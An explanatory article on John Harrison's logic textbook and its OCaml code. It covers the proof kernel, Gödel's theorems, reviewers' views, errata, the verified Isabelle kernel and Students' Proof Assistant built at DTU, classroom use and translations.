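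The kernel has two inference rules and seventeen axiom schemes. The rule *modus ponens* takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns "q". *Generalization* takes the theorem "p" and returns "for all x, p". An axiom scheme is a pattern that yields an axiom for any choice of formulas or terms. In Jensen and colleagues' list, three schemes cover "implies" and "false", six cover "for all" and equality, and eight define the other connectives and "there exists" in terms of these.

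Most systems also have an axiom that "for all x, P(x)" implies P(t) for any term t. This requires code for substitution, which is easy to get wrong. For example, "for every x there is a y different from x" is true of the integers. Simply replacing x with y gives "there is a y different from y", which is false. A correct program has to rename the inner y first.

Harrison implements substitution as an ordinary program outside the kernel, using a method due to Tarski and Donald Monk. Under one axiom scheme, some x equals t, as long as x does not occur in t. Other schemes allow equals to replace equals. If P holds of everything, it holds of the x that equals t, and so it holds of t. The kernel only has to check whether a variable occurs in a term or formula.

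Every other rule of inference is a program too. Suppose we have a theorem q and want "p implies q". The proof has three lines:

1. q, which we already have.
2. q implies (p implies q), an axiom.
3. p implies q, by modus ponens from 2 and 1.

The program is just as short:

`let add_assum p th = modusponens (axiom_addimp (concl th) p) th`

Here `th` is the theorem q, and `concl th` extracts its formula. The function `axiom_addimp` creates the axiom on line 2, and `modusponens` produces line 3. Other programs can use `add_assum` as if it were a built-in rule.

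Proofs straight from the axioms are tedious. Even "p implies p" takes three axioms and two uses of modus ponens, as Jensen, Schlichtkrull and Villadsen show in *FOL-Harrison*. Harrison writes programs for increasingly useful rules, and eventually a complete tableau prover that justifies each of its proofs through the kernel. Wiedijk points out that this construction also proves the completeness theorem for first-order logic, since the kernel can carry out a search that finds a proof of every valid formula.

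A bug in one of these programs can make a proof fail or yield a different theorem from the one intended, but it cannot produce an invalid theorem, so users have to trust only the kernel and OCaml itself. For example, Harrison corrected a faulty function call in the file of first-order derived rules, and nobody needed to re-examine the kernel.

### Tactics and readable proofs

People usually plan a proof backwards from the goal. A *tactic* is a program that replaces a goal with simpler ones. To prove "A and B", for example, a tactic sets two goals, A and B. It also supplies a function that uses the kernel to derive the theorem "A and B" from the theorems A and B. Jensen and colleagues describe how each tactic adds a step to this function. When no goals remain, the prover runs the function and builds the proof forwards. A faulty tactic might set goals that don't justify the original one, but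 the kernel would fail to produce the theorem.

A list of tactics is hard to read because it contains the instructions but not the statements they lead to. Harrison therefore adds a *declarative* style, in which the user writes the intermediate statements and the program turns each into a tactic. This style works well for proving that the relation Q, defined in terms of P, is symmetric, which is one of the problems the tableau prover could not solve.

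In the declarative version by Jensen and colleagues, the user labels the definition of Q as A, fixes x and y, and assumes Q(x, y). The user then cites A to derive that, for every z, P(z, x) holds if and only if P(z, y) does. Next, the user swaps the two sides, giving only "at once" as justification, and cites A again to conclude Q(y, x). The other direction is the same with x and y exchanged.

A reader can follow this proof without running it. The tableau prover fills the gaps between lines, and the kernel checks everything. The person supplies only a few intermediate statements, but these make an unsolved problem easy.

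### What no program can do

The last chapter, *Limitations* (2009), covers limits that better programs would not remove. It opens with worries about the foundations of mathematics, from the discovery that √2 is irrational to Cantor's infinite sets. It then turns to David Hilbert, who hoped in the 1920s to settle such worries by putting mathematics into a formal system and proving, by elementary means, that the system is free of contradictions.

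The results that ended this hope depend on sentences that refer to themselves. Take an expression containing x, and let *diag* of that expression be the result of replacing x with the whole expression in quotation marks. Applying diag to "P(diag(x))" gives

P(diag("P(diag(x))"))

This sentence applies P to diag("P(diag(x))"), which is the sentence itself. It is therefore true exactly when it has the property P. Arithmetic has no quotation marks, but a program can give every formula a code number, which can stand in for the quoted formula.

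*Tarski's theorem* is that no formula of arithmetic picks out the code numbers of exactly the true sentences. If one did, its negation could be used to construct a sentence that was true exactly when it was not true.

*Gödel's first incompleteness theorem* uses a sentence that is true exactly when it is not provable. Arithmetic can express such a sentence because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Suppose everything a system proves is true. If the system proved this sentence, the sentence would be false, so the system cannot prove it. The sentence is therefore true, and the system cannot prove its negation either. No such system can settle every question of arithmetic. The theorem requires that a program can recognise the axioms, since otherwise one could take every true sentence as an axiom. The book's definition of an axiomatizable theory left this condition out, and Harrison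 later corrected it.

*Church's theorem* is that no program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid. A short list of axioms for arithmetic is enough to prove that a program stops whenever it does. A decision procedure for validity could therefore determine whether any given program stops, by checking whether the axioms imply that it does. Alan Turing showed that no method can determine this for every program, so no improvement can turn the search methods of Chapters 3 and 4 into decision procedures for validity.

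These theorems also explain why Chapter 5 stops where it does. Integer arithmetic with addition becomes undecidable when multiplication is added, even if only in the form "x divides y" for variables x and y. Over the natural numbers, the least common multiple of n and n + 1 is n² + n, so divisibility and addition are enough to define squares. The identity (n + p)² = n² + p² + 2np then defines multiplication. The theory of the real numbers remains decidable with both operations, so the whole numbers cannot be defined among the reals using only addition, multiplication and order.

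Wiedijk praises the chapter for proving Gödel's first theorem in full and including plenty of code to experiment with. The programs calculate the code numbers of formulas, construct self-referring expressions and run Turing machines. Another program uses the Chapter 6 kernel to prove simple true statements of arithmetic from a short list of axioms, a step that the usual textbook proof only describes.

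Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It needs slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem, according to the encyclopedia article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Harrison lists it in the preface among the subjects he neglected in order to avoid undue technicalities. Most of those technicalities are in the longer of the proof's two parts.

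Write Pr(p) for the formula of arithmetic that expresses "p is provable". The proof relies on three *derivability conditions*:

- If the system proves p, it also proves Pr(p).
- The system proves that Pr(p implies q) and Pr(p) together imply Pr(q).
- The system proves that Pr(p) implies Pr(Pr(p)).

The short part of the proof assumes these conditions. Let G be Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to "not Pr(G)". The system proves that Pr(G) implies both Pr(Pr(G)) and Pr(not Pr(G)), and therefore Pr(false). If it could also prove its own consistency, "not Pr(false)", it would prove "not Pr(G)", and hence G. But then it would also prove Pr(G), which contradicts "not Pr(G)".

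Showing that a particular system meets the conditions is the long part. The last condition is especially laborious to check, because it requires carrying out an argument about proofs inside arithmetic itself. In *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Popescu and Traytel (2026) similarly prove the theorems for any logic that meets certain conditions, and check separately that particular systems meet them.

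## Code as a teaching method: reviews and classroom use

A common difficulty in teaching logic is that it has to be exact about small details, which is tedious. The long part of the proof of Gödel's second theorem is an extreme case. A simpler example is substitution, which needs a rule for renaming variables. A lecturer can work through every case of the rule and lose the class's attention, or say "rename where necessary" and leave students unsure when that is. Harrison writes the rule as a program. He has to deal with every case when he writes it, but students can then run it on a dozen formulas without renaming anything by hand.

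In his Portland slides, Harrison supported this approach with a story from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who taught abstract algebra at Caltech for three years. The hardest topic was always the Jordan canonical form, a standard way of writing a matrix. In the third year Knuth presented it as an algorithm, and "suddenly it became quite clear". This is one teacher's impression, and Knuth had already taught the course for two years by then. Harrison's other reasons are specific to logic. Turing and others analysed computation to settle which logical questions are decidable, so theorems about decidability are theorems about programs.

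Harrison promised a computational treatment only "wherever possible", and some parts of logic cannot be run as code. Chapter 2 ends with the compactness theorem, which states that an infinite set of formulas is satisfiable if every finite subset of it is. No program can examine the whole set, so the theorem needs an ordinary mathematical proof.

### Plain OCaml, and meaning before proof

A functional language lets Harrison write programs that are about as readable as textbook pseudocode but can be run. For example, the definition of a formula is a list of cases: true, false, an atomic statement, "not" applied to a formula, "and" applied to two formulas, and so on. A program that works on formulas has one line for each case. Readers can type in a formula and see the result at once. The functions don't change stored data, so running one cannot affect the others. The drawback, which Harrison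 acknowledged, is that fewer readers know such a language than know C or Java.

Harrison chose OCaml partly out of habit, since he had written HOL Light in CAML Light, OCaml's predecessor, and had kept upgrading. He avoids the language's more exotic features, such as objects, but a reader new to both logic and functional programming still has two subjects to learn. The book's appendix on the language, *OCaml made light of* (2009), gives a quick overview, though Harrison warns that it is no substitute for a programming textbook.

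Carette thought the plain style was right for the book's audience, though it leaves out abstractions that functional programmers now commonly use. He would have liked to see the code redone in idiomatic Haskell and then in Agda, a language whose types can express mathematical properties. He conceded that this would produce a research monograph instead of a textbook.

Wiedijk suspected that the OCaml code had also influenced how Harrison presents the logic. The early treatment of meaning suits a book of programs because one short function can evaluate a propositional formula, and much the same function works for a first-order formula if there are only finitely many objects. Treating meaning early also suits steps such as Skolemization, which are easiest to justify by arguing about interpretations.

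Harrison's book gives natural deduction only a few pages, which Wiedijk thought too brief. Many introductory courses teach proofs in that style, so a lecturer who used the book for one of them would need to supplement it. A group at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) has built teaching software from the book's code, but DTU has a separate program for natural deduction, NaDeA, which bachelor students use in regular courses.

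### How difficult reviewers found it

Reviewers liked the combination of theory and code. In a 2010 review, which Harrison excerpts on the book's web page, Jeremy Avigad wrote that the text moves between the two "with surprising fluidity". Another reviewer quoted there, apparently Alwen Tiu, praised the balance of intuition and rigour. Carette expected that some readers interested mainly in theory would find the code distracting, but he found it endearing. Wiedijk pointed out that they can skip it. He described the book as English prose, mathematical proofs and a program woven together, and thought a reader could follow the prose alone.

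Avigad and Wiedijk disagreed more about who could read the book. Avigad considered it accessible to a broad audience, including sufficiently advanced undergraduates. Wiedijk thought most of the material was digestible only for people already well versed in logic, though a smart novice "could in theory" understand everything. He compared the book to Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* and said both were masterpieces that scared him.

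Both judgements can be right. The book starts from nothing, and its appendices supply the background. But its seven chapters cover what Carette thought could fill four undergraduate courses, and a beginner who is comfortable with Chapter 2 may still struggle with the polynomials in Chapter 5. A teacher would probably do better to choose a few chapters than to assign the whole book.

Carette called the exercises well crafted, and Wiedijk found some of them very challenging. Exercise 5.25, for example, is about enlarging a field, a number system with division, so that its polynomials have roots. The mathematician Thomas Hales noticed that the exercise's construction doesn't achieve everything it is supposed to. Students who want routine practice can make up small formulas, work them by hand and check the answers with the code.

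Carette also worried that readers would learn so much that they would think they were experts. He warned that building a real system is "a significantly more subtle business" than writing the book's elegant versions of the algorithms. This is true of the satisfiability solvers in Chapter 2, whose fast modern versions depend on low-level details.

### What running the code does and doesn't check

An author can run a program before printing it, which catches many of the errors that survive in pseudocode. Harrison's errata page, last updated in August 2019, has about fifty entries, and only a few concern code.

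One error is in the simplifier of Chapter 2, which removes the constants "true" and "false" from formulas. It turns "p if and only if false" into "not p". If p is "false", the program returns "not false", which is equivalent to the right answer, "true", but not fully simplified. Running the program reveals this only if someone tries that case. Roland Zumkeller and Sean McLaughlin, who reported the error, were also translating the code into Haskell, which meant going through it line by line.

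Another error is in number 27 of Pelletier's test problems. The code accompanying the book included the premise "nothing that is U is R" instead of "nothing that is V is R". The rest of the problem treats U and V alike, so the wrong version is also valid, and a correct prover will prove it. Finding the mistake therefore required comparing the formula with Pelletier's original.

OCaml's type checker doesn't catch everything either. It accepts the appendix's function for testing whether a number is odd, which never stops on some inputs. And nothing checks the mathematical prose. One line of a printed proof has a p where it should have a q, so that a formula holds exactly when it doesn't. A corollary in Chapter 5 lacks a necessary assumption. Running the code can at least expose some slips in the text. For example, one formula has 19 universal quantifiers according to the text, but the book's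 code produces 17.

Carette raised a related point about the decision procedures of Chapter 5. Harrison justifies the methods mathematically, but nobody has proved that the OCaml programs carry them out correctly. Carette thought this was not strictly necessary, because in most cases one can easily verify the results. The Gröbner basis proof that y² = 0 implies y = 0 is a good example. It assumes y² = 0 and zy = 1, and one can summarise it in a single identity:

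z² · y² − (zy + 1)(zy − 1) = 1

Under the two assumptions, the left side is 0, so 0 = 1. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out, even if the program that found it has bugs. The procedure for the real numbers is harder to check this way because its answer depends on a long series of sign tables.

### Proving the kernel sound

The kernel in Chapter 6 is small enough to be proved sound in full. Jensen and colleagues at DTU wrote their own version in Isabelle/HOL, a full-scale proof assistant, and proved its soundness there. They note that the book's own soundness argument leaves most of the work to the reader and covers the rules on paper, not the code.

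Their proof has one case for each rule and axiom scheme. Isabelle's automatic tools proved most cases without help. The harder cases included the schemes with conditions, such as "some x equals t", which requires that x not occur in t. Without that condition, the kernel would accept "some x equals x + 1", which is false for the integers. To justify the scheme, the team first had to prove that changing the value of x doesn't change the value of t if x doesn't occur in t.

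When a condition fails, Harrison's code raises an error. Functions in Isabelle/HOL cannot do that, so the new kernel returns the theorem "true", which is useless but harmless.

Isabelle then generated Standard ML code from the verified definitions. The team translated the rest of Harrison's interactive prover into the same language and built it on the new kernel. They ran his examples in both versions and got the same output.

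Every theorem the prover produces is therefore true under every interpretation, provided that Isabelle, its code generator and ML's type system work correctly. The team also pointed out a weakness: someone could write a function that returns "false" as a theorem, export it with the kernel, and forget to add it to the list of rules that the soundness proof covers. Isabelle would still accept the proof, and only a person comparing the exported functions with that list would notice.

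The verification doesn't extend to the programs built on the kernel. For instance, only Harrison's informal argument supports the claim that the tableau prover will find a proof whenever one exists. The verification also doesn't ensure that a user has typed in the intended formula, so the verified prover would have accepted the misstated problem 27 too.

### The Students' Proof Assistant

*Students' Proof Assistant (SPA)* (Schlichtkrull, Villadsen and From, 2019) describes the teaching tool that the DTU group developed from the verified prover as a miniature proof assistant inside Isabelle. The group simplified Harrison's definition of formulas, which has to serve both propositional and first-order logic in the book. They also closed the gap in the soundness check by defining the type of theorems as exactly the set of provable formulas, so Isabelle rejects any kernel function that could return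 something else. A year earlier, they had decided against defining such a type because they thought one more concept might confuse students.

Students write declarative proofs in SPA, such as the proof that Q is symmetric. The paper compares that proof with versions in Isabelle's own language and in TLAPS, another proof assistant, and the three have nearly the same structure. The group concludes that students can transfer what they learn to full-scale systems. That is plausible, but the similarity between the proofs doesn't show that students can make the transfer.

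The more ambitious exercise is Andrews's challenge, a problem of nested "if and only if" statements. Jensen, Schlichtkrull and Villadsen published the verified prover in an online archive of Isabelle proofs, in *First-Order Logic According to Harrison* (2017), and From supplied a proof of the challenge, about 150 lines long, in July 2018. At one point the automatic prover must derive B from "A if and only if B" and A, but it never seems to finish. The group therefore wrote a short function that derives B directly by calling the kernel.

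They suggest that students write such functions themselves. This is a good exercise because students have to work out which axioms and derived rules are available and how to combine them. It is also safe, because the kernel prevents mistakes in their code from producing invalid theorems.

### Use in courses

When Schlichtkrull and colleagues described SPA in 2019, they had used it only "in a few educational scenarios", but they were planning a new automated reasoning course in which it would play a central role. This is the best-documented classroom use of Harrison's work, though it involves software descended from one chapter, not the book as a main textbook.

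There is less evidence of classroom use elsewhere. The Free University of Bozen-Bolzano used the book in a computational logic lab in 2011. The University of Edinburgh had it on a reading list for 2025–26, though the course did not run that year. Being on a reading list means that a lecturer recommends the book, but not necessarily that they teach from it.

No published study seems to have measured what students learn from the book. The nearest evidence is a survey in Jacobsen and Villadsen's *Teaching Functional Programmers Logic and Metatheory* (2022) of students who used a related approach, studying logical systems written as programs in Isabelle/HOL. The students said they had experimented with the programs and felt that the programs helped them understand the concepts, but they did not feel confident about designing and implementing formal systems of their own. The survey recorded opinions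 rather than test results, and Jacobsen and Villadsen call for further studies. Still, the students' doubts fit Carette's warning that understanding a small, clean implementation is far from being able to build a real one.

### Translations and upkeep

Harrison hoped in 2009 that others would translate the code, and expected its plain style to make this fairly easy. The fullest translation appears to be in F#, a close relative of OCaml. The project page, *Code and Examples from John Harrison's "Handbook of Practical Logic*, explains that the code stays as close as possible to the original so that readers can follow along with the book. The translation targets Visual Studio 2010 and 2012, so it is also dated.

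The other translations are partial:

- **Haskell.** Zumkeller and McLaughlin had finished a significant part by 2009, but in 2012 Wiedijk was still inviting Haskell programmers to produce an attractive version. Ben Lynn's web tutorial covers Chapters 2 and 3.
- **Standard ML.** The DTU version covers the interactive prover. A programmer called pqnelson (2022), in *Basic normalization of propositional logic, in Standard ML*, translated some of Chapter 2.
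- **Python.** Philip Zucker has published a first instalment as a blog post, *Harrison Handbook in Python pt 1*.
- **Scala.** Isabelle can export the verified kernel to Scala, but someone would still have to translate the rest of the prover.

The original code no longer runs on a current version of OCaml without some changes, mostly because of problems with the tools around it. The plain functional code has needed little change. Harrison tested the code with OCaml 3.09.3. From version 3.10 it needs a separate program, camlp5, which lets readers type formulas in ordinary notation instead of as nested OCaml expressions. In 2009 Harrison complained about the "ineptly managed" change to OCaml's built-in tool for this. OCaml's developers later removed the library for exact arithmetic on large numbers from the standard distribution. A repository called *ocaml atp* has slight modifications and instructions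 for OCaml 4, including how to install that library.

Harrison offers people who report errors an acknowledgment in "any future edition", but Cambridge University Press still listed only the 2009 edition in early 2026. New readers have to get corrections from his errata page, and will probably want a copy of the code from someone other than him.
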